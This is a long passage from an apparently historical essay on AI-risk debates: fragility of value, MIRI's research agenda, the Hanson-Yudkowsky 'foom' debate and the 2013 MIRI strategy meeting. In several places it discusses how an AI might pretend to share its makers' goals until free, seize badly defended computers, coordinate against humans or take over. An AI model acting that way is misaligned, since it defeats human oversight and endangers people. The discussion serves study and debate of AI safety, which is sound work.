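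Yudkowsky's plan treated agreement as a matter of degree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt would "fail visibly and safely". The plan therefore had a third possible outcome besides triumph and extinction, in which the AI stopped and everyone survived.

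In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (Hibbard, 2005), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin wrote that Yudkowsky's new plan improved on his earlier work in one respect, since it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". But he objected that Yudkowsky discounted the politics of the period before superintelligence. This seems fair, since Yudkowsky had compared arguing about an AI's goals at that stage to planning the victory party before the revolution. By 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky called the choice of an AI's values "an extremely meta operation", in which the builders don't impress their personal values on the machine.

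### Why one missing value might matter so much

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that an approximate list of human values would not be enough. If it were, there would be no need for such an indirect goal.

Yudkowsky began from the claim that human values exist in human brains because of a particular evolutionary history. A machine with a different origin would have no reason to share them, and if nothing powerful still held them, nothing would bring them back. He argued that even boredom is not universal. A common objection is that any intelligent mind has to explore, but he replied that most possible minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity. He also argued that a superintelligence would not notice that its goals were wrong and rewrite them, because it would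 have only those goals to judge by.

The essay gives two examples besides the mind that never tires of a single experience. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care what the feelings are about. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so there is no one to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether such a mind was possible.

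In each example, a value is missing completely. Yudkowsky also made a broader claim, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky wrote that the value an AI creates from an exact 1000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness "falls off rapidly" if one starts to "mutate" the specification. The examples don't provide enough support for this claim, because changing a few bytes is a different kind of error from deleting a whole value.

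### From five theses to a research plan

In May 2013 the institute set out the steps from these ideas to its research priorities, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. The theses are:

- **Intelligence explosion:** a sufficiently smart AI could improve itself to a very high level in a short time.
- **Orthogonality:** a mind can be extremely capable and have almost any goal.
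- **Convergent instrumental goals:** most goals give a mind reasons to acquire the same things, such as matter and energy.
- **Complexity of value:** no short computer program could describe what people want, even after idealising it.
- **Fragility of value:** a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value.

Each claim adds something to the others. *Complexity of value* explains that if goodness were simple, good goals could be easy to write down even if machines with alien goals were possible. Value could also be complex without being fragile, just as a novel takes many words to specify but is still mostly intact with one page missing.

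MIRI drew two conclusions, which it called lemmas, from the theses. The first was indirect normativity, Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is right instead of a list of goals. An AI told to "make people happy", for example, would turn everyone's pleasure centres up to maximum. The AI should instead be designed to study how people make decisions and work out what they would decide under better conditions, as in coherent extrapolated volition. The second was that a Friendly AI would take much more work to build than an unfriendly one. Its goals had to be right, and the rest of the system had to be clean enough for those goals to survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". A cruder AI that rewrote itself by something like trial and error could start an intelligence explosion without meeting either requirement.

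The first priority that followed was to start early on indirect normativity and stable self-improvement, because nobody could describe how to do either even with infinite computing power, and basic research is slow. The second was to give a Friendly AI project an advantage over careless rivals. MIRI suspected that this advantage would depend more on attracting the smartest researchers than on owning giant supercomputers. It worried less about bad people building AI than about nobody knowing how to build a good one, so it favoured research over trying to stop anyone from building AI.

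This is strong evidence that the all-or-nothing picture influenced a research agenda, since MIRI gave fragility as a reason at the time. But fragility explains only part of the plan, the interest in indirect normativity. The work on stable self-improvement and the need for a lead over rival projects depend more on the expected intelligence explosion. Someone who thought human values were robust would still want an AI's goals to survive many rewrites, and would still fear that a careless rival might build one first.

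MIRI described Friendly AI as "more like a satisficing threshold" than something to improve by 10% at a time. On this view, an AI that got 70% of human values right was a failure, not a partial success that further work could raise to 80%. Research on partial misalignment would have had little purpose except to find out how to avoid it.

Above the threshold, however, MIRI was quite tolerant of differences between projects. If two projects both got indirect normativity right, but one had researchers who were 20% nicer and kinder, MIRI hoped the results would be about equally good, because each AI would work from idealised human wishes and not from its makers' characters. This is consistent with fragility, because a good procedure can correct errors in what people first tell it, while errors in a fixed list are permanent. But the procedure itself still has to be right. Its designers must decide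 whose wishes count and how to idealise them, and the post gives no reason to think that mistakes in these decisions would be less harmful than mistakes in a list.

### Ten components of value

Suppose a good future has ten components, such as friendship, novelty and conscious experience, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. If the scores are added, a zero for one component lowers the highest possible total by a tenth, but if they are multiplied, it makes the result zero.

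| Outcome | Value if components add | Value if components multiply |
|---|---|---|
| One component lost, nine perfect | 90% | 0% |
| Every component at 90% | 90% | about 35% |
| Every component at 99% | 99% | about 90% |

The boredom example works only if values combine by something like multiplication, so that other good things lose their worth when they never vary. Even then, a missing component is far worse than a small error in every component. A future worth 35% of the best one is a terrible loss, but it isn't worthless, and the all-or-nothing picture rules out such intermediate outcomes. Small errors become ruinous only if there are many essential components. With a hundred components at 90% each, the product is about 0.003%.

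The table describes finished worlds, but designers specify a goal, and a powerful AI can turn a small error in that goal into a large error in the world. Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide among the ten components. True value is the product of the components, so the best division is ten units each. But the AI maximizes a weighted sum, in which the first component has a weight of 1.01 and the others have a weight of 1. It therefore spends all 100 units on the first component, leaving the other nine with nothing and making the true value zero.

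Now suppose the AI multiplies the components, as it should, using the weights as exponents, but gives the first one 11% of the total weight instead of 10%. It will spend 11 units on the first component and about 9.9 on each of the others, and lose only about half of one percent of the value. This larger error in the weights does almost no harm because the AI still provides some of everything. So the way an AI trades one good thing against another can matter more than the accuracy of its weights.

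Carlsmith describes a more general version of the argument, known as "extremal Goodhart". Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. A slightly wrong goal may agree well with the right one across the options people normally face, but a very strong optimiser searches a far larger set of options, where the two goals may no longer agree. If the goals are unrelated there, the highest possible score on the wrong goal is no evidence of an option's true worth, and one should expect the option to be worth as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is probably nothing.

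This can happen with a hiring exam. The top scorer among a hundred ordinary applicants is probably good at the job, but the top scorer among everybody on Earth may well have stolen the answers. Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because its defenders need to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

### Faces without noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people had worried about the wrong kind of error. Yudkowsky's examples, she wrote, show only that value does not survive having a component set to zero, which is a "weird usage of 'fragile'". Human faces are fragile by the same standard, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might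 forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace guessed that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after deep learning changed the method.

She also argued that human values cover a region rather than a single point, because people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on accidents along the way. If an AI's values fall somewhere in that region, the future should be no worse on average than one decided by another person. To conclude that AI will be disastrous, one therefore has to show that alignment will be too imperfect, not merely imperfect, and nobody knows how close an AI's values need to be to human ones.

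Grace named two ways an AI's values could end up different from ours. First, training uses a limited number of examples, so the AI may learn a slightly different pattern from the intended one, though more data reduces this problem. Second, training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its makers' goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. The analogy with faces doesn't show that this second problem is unlikely, because an image generator has no reason to deceive anyone.

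Another difficulty with the analogy is that a face generator produces typical faces, while an optimiser looks for extremes. If you search for the image that a network scores as most face-like, you may get something that no person would recognise as a face. Grace's argument is therefore convincing against the fear that builders will forget a value, but weaker against extremal Goodhart. Whether value is fragile depends on what sort of error the AI's goals contain and how hard the AI optimises for them.

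### People as paperclip maximisers

Carlsmith points out that nothing in the extremal argument restricts it to machines, so if small differences in values are ruinous, they should be ruinous between people too. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeated the best experience forever, or one where everyone lived inside a machine that supplied pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Utilitarians who want the most happiness and those who want only the least suffering agree about most everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

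Taken far enough, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self, since reading a book tomorrow might change your values slightly. Carlsmith does not believe this and does not attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they had that much power. But he argues that anyone who accepts the premises needs a reason not to follow them to this absurd conclusion.

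One possible reason is that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Coherent extrapolated volition depends on a good deal of such agreement, because the AI acts only where human wishes cohere and would otherwise do very little. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Human minds are also messy, and also resolve their inconsistencies in ways that depend on accidents. So even if reflection would lead people to agree, the pessimist has to explain why it would not do the same for an AI that learned its values from them.

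Carlsmith later separated fragility from the question of whether an AI would seize power. If taking over were extremely easy, an AI might do it just to get the last 1% of what it wanted, even if a human-run world already gave it the other 99%. An AI with perfect values might also take over, as a benevolent ruler. Fragility mainly affects how good or bad the world is afterwards. When success is uncertain, however, it also affects whether an AI would attempt a takeover. If an AI's ideal future is worthless to us, ours may be worthless to the AI, which then has more to gain from a risky attempt.

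He also questioned whether a capable AI must optimise so hard. An AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest, but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean, might behave almost exactly like one that had them right in ordinary use. An AI might also get most of what it wanted from a small amount of resources, or care about how it acts as well as about results. Such properties would make an imperfect AI less dangerous without making its values more accurate. MIRI's 2013 theses do not mention these properties, although anyone who expected goals to be only roughly right would have an obvious reason to study them.

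### Understanding values and caring about them

Language models provided some evidence in the dispute. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) that OpenAI's GPT-4 had made value identification look easier than MIRI had expected. He defined this part of alignment as giving a machine an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. Builders could therefore describe outcomes to a later model like GPT-4, ask whether they were good, and use its answers as the function. Barnett accepted that making an AI care about the answers was a separate problem.

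He supported the historical claim with quotations. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised somebody else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If MIRI expected language to come just before superintelligence, it had no reason to plan on using language models to help specify values.

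In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said he had stressed the complexity of human wishes because it makes them harder to get into an AI's preferences, and that an AI can predict a preference perfectly without sharing it. Barnett answered that he had never accused MIRI of thinking a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

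MIRI's own documents support Barnett's claim that it treated specification as a serious obstacle, and also MIRI's claim that it never expected specification to be enough. In a technical agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI called it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions in a form a machine could read. In the 2013 example of an AI that maximises everyone's pleasure, the AI follows its instructions, but the instructions are wrong. However, the agenda added that an AI clever enough to work out human intentions would still have to be built to pursue them, and Yudkowsky had written as early as 2004 that choosing a good goal was not the hardest problem.

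GPT-4 provides only limited evidence on whether value is fragile. Because it can discuss boredom, illusion and consciousness, builders are unlikely to omit one of them by accident, which supports Grace. But its answers to ordinary moral questions do not show what would happen if a much more powerful system searched for the outcome that GPT-4 rated highest. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement. That standard is sensible for an assistant but less obviously so for a machine that nobody can correct.

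In a further reply in the same discussion, someone on MIRI's side gave more weight to the opacity of deep learning, which had made success less likely because nobody can read a network's goals from its parameters. They also argued that other properties one would want to instil, such as corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and a preference for low impact, are not ordinary human values and so are not in the training data. Another commenter objected that people write about these concepts too, so a language model could learn them. Others asked what observation would show that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and has none of its own, and nobody in the thread proposed a decisive test.

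Vojta Kovarik, who broadly shared MIRI's view, conceded that current language models do care about our preferences, but wrote that the real problem is getting powerful AIs to care robustly. By this he meant that they should not also care about conflicting things, should carry the right values into new situations, and should still behave well under much stronger optimisation. An AI could meet any of these conditions to a greater or lesser degree. Practical experience so far also suggests a problem of degree. According to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the main trouble developers have had with their models' goals is misaligned personas, in which a model adopts a character that behaves badly.

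## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In planning for Friendly AI, Yudkowsky assumed that one machine would soon hold decisive power, so its goals would determine everything. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected many AIs to share the world with many people and firms. If he was right, researchers could study that world's laws, markets and rival values in advance. That work would be of little use if, as Yudkowsky expected, one system took over almost as soon as such a world appeared.

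In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias* whether explosive growth would happen inside one project or across a whole economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an intelligence explosion. Both expected radical change. Hanson thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition in the next century that would take several years and make economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster.

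### One project ahead of everyone

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later, and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

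Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. He described a man who buys one bond and spends the interest every year. The man's total earnings rise in a straight line, slightly more steeply than before, whereas reinvesting the interest would make them grow exponentially. Engelbart's tools had produced only small gains, he argued, but an AI that redesigned its own mind could use every gain to make further improvements.

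Yudkowsky used *F*(*t*) for the curve that progress follows when people do the research at a steady pace. For the case where the product of the research, *y*, does the research instead, he replaced time with *y* to get d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*). A straight line, *F*(*t*) = *At*, then becomes d*y*/d*t* = *Ay*, which is exponential growth. Computing power was already growing exponentially, so for computers that design computers he wrote d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which rises without limit as *t* approaches *C*.

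Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement should either die out or accelerate sharply, because smooth growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He did not think a real machine would reach infinity, and he expected too many jumps and bottlenecks for any equation to predict its path.

Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect a sudden jump in AI capability, and thought any one of them might be enough. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which he took as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. An AI that needed fifty years to make its planned improvements might seize thousands of badly defended computers and finish much sooner. Processors ran at two billion steps a second and neurons at about a hundred, so the first program that could think well might think very fast. He wrote that a foom lasting two years would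 still support his argument, and did not insist on a takeover within a week.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate the danger of relying on past trends. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes, a rate that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky called this multiplier *k* and used it to sort forecasts about AI. If *k* is below one, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above one, the economy speeds up steadily, which was roughly Hanson's position as Yudkowsky understood it. If it is far above one, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky treated the true value of *k* as an open problem and wanted each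 side to state its growth curves precisely enough for history to refute some of them.

A high multiplier does not explain why a single project would win, since every project might benefit from it. Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs would struggle to share what they learned. Two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would form their own concepts of it, and their later thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Programmers in 2008 seldom bought learned knowledge from one another's systems, and usually had each program learn from scratch. Improvements would therefore stay with the project that made them. He also thought AI development contained "upward cliffs", where even a project that had shared everything until the day before could make one more discovery and become able to take over the world.

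### Growth across many firms

Hanson distrusted mathematical arguments for infinite growth, because anyone can produce that result on paper by picking two factors that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns. He argued that in a real economy dozens of factors change together and many of them speed one another up, yet the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

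Hanson also guessed that an AI would have to become more capable by twenty orders of magnitude to go from below human ability to power over the whole world. Twenty deep insights that each doubled its capability would supply only six, and he saw no sign, in AI research or in evolution, of a long run of such insights still to be found. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would need far less improvement. Once some years of work had brought it to the critical point, a gain of two to six orders of magnitude would let it develop nanotechnology, and the rest would follow from that. On those figures, Hanson's twenty insights would be just enough. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how capable an AI must become before nobody can stop it.

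In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson argued that new technologies begin with many incompatible designs and then converge on standards. He distinguished a system's architecture (its most important and least modular features) from its content (the many small parts that developers can add or swap). If AIs improved mainly by gaining content, and firms traded content in standard forms, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one firm getting far ahead. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would produce human-level intelligence. He was fond of Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer a large body of common-sense knowledge.

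Hanson expected ordinary institutions to handle much of the danger. He wrote that we should let people raise pit bulls only if they can pay for the harm the dogs may do, and that AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could cover plausible damage. Developers and insurers who feared large claims would test the systems and slow development. Firms that feared losing the race could buy shares in one another. He compared this to Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers and can sometimes buy control of a threatening country instead of fighting it.

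Yudkowsky thought humans would be in trouble even if Hanson were right that AIs would share improvements with one another. AIs could not pass those improvements to biological brains, so humanity would be "like a country that no one can invest in". He argued that the AIs would gain by excluding slow, unproductive people from the legal system. Hanson replied that AIs would need property law to keep peace among themselves and would not want to threaten it. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", he added that economists already understood how wholly selfish agents cooperate. Yudkowsky answered that AIs could inspect their advisers' source code and watch all their investments at once, so they would have no trouble coordinating against humans.

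Yudkowsky had the stronger argument in this exchange, because an institution can survive the exclusion of one group. Colonial powers, for example, have often kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from people too weak to resist. But the exchange also weakens the all-or-nothing view. Both men were discussing a world of many AIs, where the outcome for humans depended on bargaining power, law and the difficulty of coordination, all of which vary by degree.

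### Two lists of questions

In "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson asked whether "friendly AI" was mainly about how the winners of a race to build AI would treat the losers, or about whether the AIs would turn on their makers. Yudkowsky chose the second "without the tiniest trace of hesitation". Because he thought value was fragile, he called the task a "win-or-fail math problem". He wanted research on specifying the goals of one system and keeping them stable.

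Hanson suggested that developers could test an AI's values as it passed through near-human levels, and slow down when they needed more time. Yudkowsky rejected testing because an AI under its makers' control is in a different situation from one that can overpower them, so good behaviour under control is poor evidence of how it would behave once it could overpower them. Hanson asked to hear more about why such tests would be completely uninformative.

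This disagreement affects whether partial misalignment is worth studying, since there is little reason to study weak AIs with flawed goals if nothing learned from them carries over to strong ones. This objection to testing weak AIs is strongest when strong ones are far more capable, so Yudkowsky's low opinion of testing depended partly on his forecast of a sudden jump in capability.

Hanson's list included liability, insurance, property rights, the inequality that a race might cause, and a way to study value drift. In "Evolved Desires", he argued that if power stayed divided, selection would shape what future creatures wanted, and that existing mathematics could help predict the result.

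Hanson's main example was attitudes to risk. Suppose that in each generation a lineage can stay the same size or take a gamble equally likely to double it or cut it to 40%. The gamble raises its average size by 20%. But one win and one loss leave the lineage at 80% of its original size, so a lineage that gambles every time will usually shrink. Hanson concluded that selection favours creatures that are very cautious about disasters that strike the whole lineage at once, and quite relaxed about risks that fall on its members separately.

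Hanson was arguing against Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, who expected evolved creatures to value a 1% chance of controlling everything as highly as a peaceful 1% share. Such creatures might start terrible wars over the solar system. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's result for repeated gambles whose outcomes multiply, but noted that creatures with different ultimate goals would behave in the same cautious way. Selection might therefore be a guide to how future beings act but not to what they want.

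Yudkowsky had considered a world of divided power and found it "obviously abhorrent". He expected rivals to waste most of the universe's resources on defence and on racing to seize more. If AIs improved too slowly for one to take over, he would hope for uploads, human minds copied into computers, to set up a central constitution under majority control. He wanted to end a divided world as soon as possible, whereas Hanson wanted to know how it would work.

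### Change in values from one generation to the next

In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson described history as a slow accumulation of innovations in bodies, minds and economies. He counted beliefs and values as part of that inheritance and expected them to keep changing. Uploaded people, for instance, might be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them were still alive. Such changes did not seem terrible to him. He expected people from earlier eras to survive "on the margins" of later worlds, because even limited property rights would give them a tiny fraction of an enormous income.

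Yudkowsky asked what good Hanson's future would contain if hardly anybody in it valued that good for its own sake. He argued that if the answer was none, Hanson had described "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it does not say what good the future would contain.

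Drift played a much smaller part in Yudkowsky's own forecast. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that the values of an AI improving itself haphazardly might drift for a while, but would freeze forever once the AI became clever enough to prevent further change.

In his later writing, Hanson relied more openly on agreements between generations. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested aiming for AI systems with good values that would provably persist in every system those AIs went on to build. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson argued that it was easier and safer for older generations to pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties, and to enforce the contracts. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argued that modest savings and secure property rights could protect people's descendants from richer rivals. He also saw an advantage in differing tastes, since people who prefer mountain views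 will not outbid you for a house by the sea.

Hanson applied the argument directly to AI risk in September 2025, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a response to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's summary, the book argues that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it leaves the conditions of its training, so a powerful AI will probably want something worthless to us and kill us to get it. He objected that selection and culture also shape human descendants, so the same reasoning would count against any descendants who changed. He doubted that joy is rare among possible minds, that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want later, and that people can influence AIs only early on. He thought people might have a long time to observe AIs' behaviour and reward what they liked.

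A reader replied that valuable things survive because beings who care about them deliberately create others who do. Random changes to an engine's blueprint will ruin it, but a good engineer can change the design safely. This reply answers the charge that Yudkowsky's argument condemns all change, but it makes human history harder to explain. Nobody designed the change in values between medieval Europe and the present, yet most people today do not think it destroyed everything good. They may be biased, since they judge by the values that change produced.

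Hanson later came to see drift as a danger too, though one that can arise without AI. In a Jim Rutt Show episode about the danger of cultural drift (*Transcript of EP 235*), he said that people are rightly cautious about changing things that much else depends on, and that their fundamental values should be the clearest example.

The 2008 exchange left a large gap between the two positions. Nobody tried to estimate how quickly values would change under competition, which ones selection would preserve, or how much of the future's worth would be lost if the others disappeared. "Evolved Desires" came closest, but it dealt mainly with attitudes to risk.

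### Whose questions researchers took up

The early field mostly followed Yudkowsky. MIRI left insurance, property and trade among AIs out of its 2013 research priorities. Hanson continued much of his programme himself. In *Detailed Description of "AI as Software Broad Analysis"*, Hanson (2015) proposed a project to the Future of Life Institute, arguing that solutions in AI safety should depend on context. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* described an economy of uploaded minds in detail. Competition among many AIs later became a central subject in research on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence without a sudden takeover.

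Hanson had warned about this imbalance during the debate. He approved of somebody planning for an AI that could take over the world, even if the chance was small. But he feared that if enough people overestimated the chance, it would draw "too much attention from other important scenarios". In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, AI Impacts reported his similar complaint that AI risk took up far too large a share of serious thinking about the future. It also reported his view that futurists should study scenarios roughly in proportion to their likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences.

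The debate is better evidence that forecasts shaped research than anything in the history of Maxipok. Hanson and Yudkowsky knew each other's arguments well, but they expected different kinds of takeoff, drew up different lists of questions, and gave their forecasts as the reason. The main rival explanation is professional habit. Yudkowsky remarked that Hanson's model had "a distinctly economic zeitgeist", and said that his own profession was to look inside the mind that economists treat as a black box. Hanson might have studied markets and Yudkowsky minds because of their professions, whatever speed of takeoff they expected.

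The forecast probably also affected who joined the field. Hanson told AI Impacts that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. Anyone who agreed had a good reason to work on something else, while those who expected a sudden, decisive event had a reason to start immediately. The early field would therefore have leaned towards the второй group's questions even if nobody in it had changed a colleague's mind.

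### The forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Growth has so far been less local than Yudkowsky expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming, four months after OpenAI released a version of o1. DeepSeek also used R1's written answers to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had designed. Knowledge therefore passed from one company's model to models from two others as ordinary text, which Yudkowsky's argument about incompatible minds had made seem unlikely. In late 2026 several companies are still competing for the lead.

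Progress has also been fast but gradual. The research group METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. This is much faster than ordinary economic growth, but it resembles Hanson's steady compounding more than a leap from obscurity to world power. People have had years to use, test and argue about moderately capable AIs.

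Hanson did worse on the nature of intelligence. He expected progress to come from many specialised tools, and AI Impacts reported that in 2019 he still said the key to intelligence was having many tools that were not fully general. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that human-like skill at a job such as biology research would require a whole mind that could also learn many other jobs. The leading models of 2026 are general systems that write software, prove theorems and discuss law. Developers built them by training a fairly simple architecture on vast amounts of text, which is close to what Hanson called fantasy. Cyc did not lead to these models. Hanson was right, however, that an AI would have to inherit "big chunks" of human knowledge, and Yudkowsky was wrong to expect that deep insight would make enormous quantities of data unnecessary.

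Yudkowsky had also listed some outcomes that his analysis ruled out. In one, programmers improve an AI that does little to modify itself until it reaches human level, then the level of a very smart human and slightly beyond, and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly with no explosion. AI has already followed much of that path in mathematics and programming, which is evidence against his analysis. But he expected the fastest growth to begin once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. By late 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing part of the research, so the feedback loop he described had begun, though people still directed much of the work.

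## The 2013 strategy meeting between MIRI and its critics

In 2008 Hanson asked Yudkowsky why tests on weak AIs would be completely uninformative about strong ones. On 27 October 2013 three other critics discussed the question with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. They were Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic; and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science.

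Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a 62-page transcript of their discussion. MIRI (2014) said it had edited and paraphrased the recording for clarity, length and privacy. Steinhardt drafted a summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky supplied his own wording where he thought Steinhardt had put his views badly, and MIRI published the result once all five were satisfied. The transcript is therefore a better guide to the speakers' positions than to their exact words. It is still unusually good evidence of why MIRI chose its problems, because the people who set the agenda had to defend it to critics who knew the subject.

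### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky had explained in May 2012 why GiveWell would not recommend donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. As he understood the plan, the institute wanted to design a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) for an AI too powerful for anyone to stop.

Karnofsky first argued against MIRI from its own premises. If a small error in the formula, or in the AI's picture of the world, would lead to catastrophe, then switching on such a machine was extremely dangerous however good the theory behind it. Even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. He wrote that complex plans usually fail when people cannot try them out and learn from the results. Someone could therefore share MIRI's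 belief in fragility without adopting its agenda, and conclude instead that researchers should look for ways to avoid staking everything on one attempt.

Karnofsky suggested building "tool AI" instead. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky divided a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action *A* would most increase some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. It then either explains *A* to the user, which makes it a tool, or carries *A* out, which makes it an agent. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he thought a very capable AI probably could too. People could use it to work on the theory of Friendly AI and to test a utility function before giving it to any agent.

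He also doubted that there would be a "discrete jump" to general intelligence. Specialised programs were overtaking people in one field after another, and might change the world so much before a general AI arrived that earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

Other complaints had nothing to do with AI. Karnofsky thought the institute published little and had few impressive endorsements. A 2009 theft also bothered him, because it had cost the institute $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080. Muehlhauser read a draft of the complaints and generally agreed that they were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

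### Safety from the start or safety added later

At the meeting, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should. He had never had much hope of finding a careless project thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world, and giving it results that would make its AI safe. In his view, the builders would need to have worked with great care from the beginning. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers design very differently from programs that only have to get a job done. He thought the quickest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised programs, which nobody would choose if safety came first.

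Steinhardt thought that the more technical research people did on safety, the later in development someone could add it. Building it in from the start would require the least research but the most persuasion.

Amodei tested the claim with an example. Suppose Google built a visual system about as good as the human visual cortex, using neural networks whose workings nobody could follow. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put it inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm fairly well and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He grew nervous about using similar methods to choose actions, and despaired at using them to choose how an AI would rewrite itself. He wanted a design that established in advance which parts could safely be less rigorous, and he doubted that anyone could impose such a design on a finished AI.

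Steinhardt extended the sliding scale in a January 2014 follow-up conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) also published. He recommended thinking about a range of systems, from existing ones to those a few decades away, because researchers make more progress when they can turn a very hard problem into a series of gradually harder ones. Muehlhauser agreed that the easier problems might yield useful insights. But he thought a strongly self-improving AI posed a different kind of problem from a self-driving car, because the AI's makers could not keep testing it, switching it off and adjusting it.

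Muehlhauser was nevertheless fairly optimistic about one continuous route. Engineers had formally verified seL4, a small operating-system core, and ran it alongside unverified software. He could imagine engineers doing the same with an AI's decision-making core a couple of decades later.

### Proof and statistical guarantees

Everyone at the meeting agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a Mars rover. Steinhardt saw this as a reason to rely less on formal proof and more on statistics, while Yudkowsky thought it called for something closer to proof.

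If the draws from a barrel really were independent and alike, and a thousand had gone well, Yudkowsky would trust the chance of failure on the next draw to be below one in a thousand. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, puts it at 1 in 1,002. But the formula works only if the next draw comes from the same barrel, and he thought that an AI's first act as a superintelligence would be a draw from a different one.

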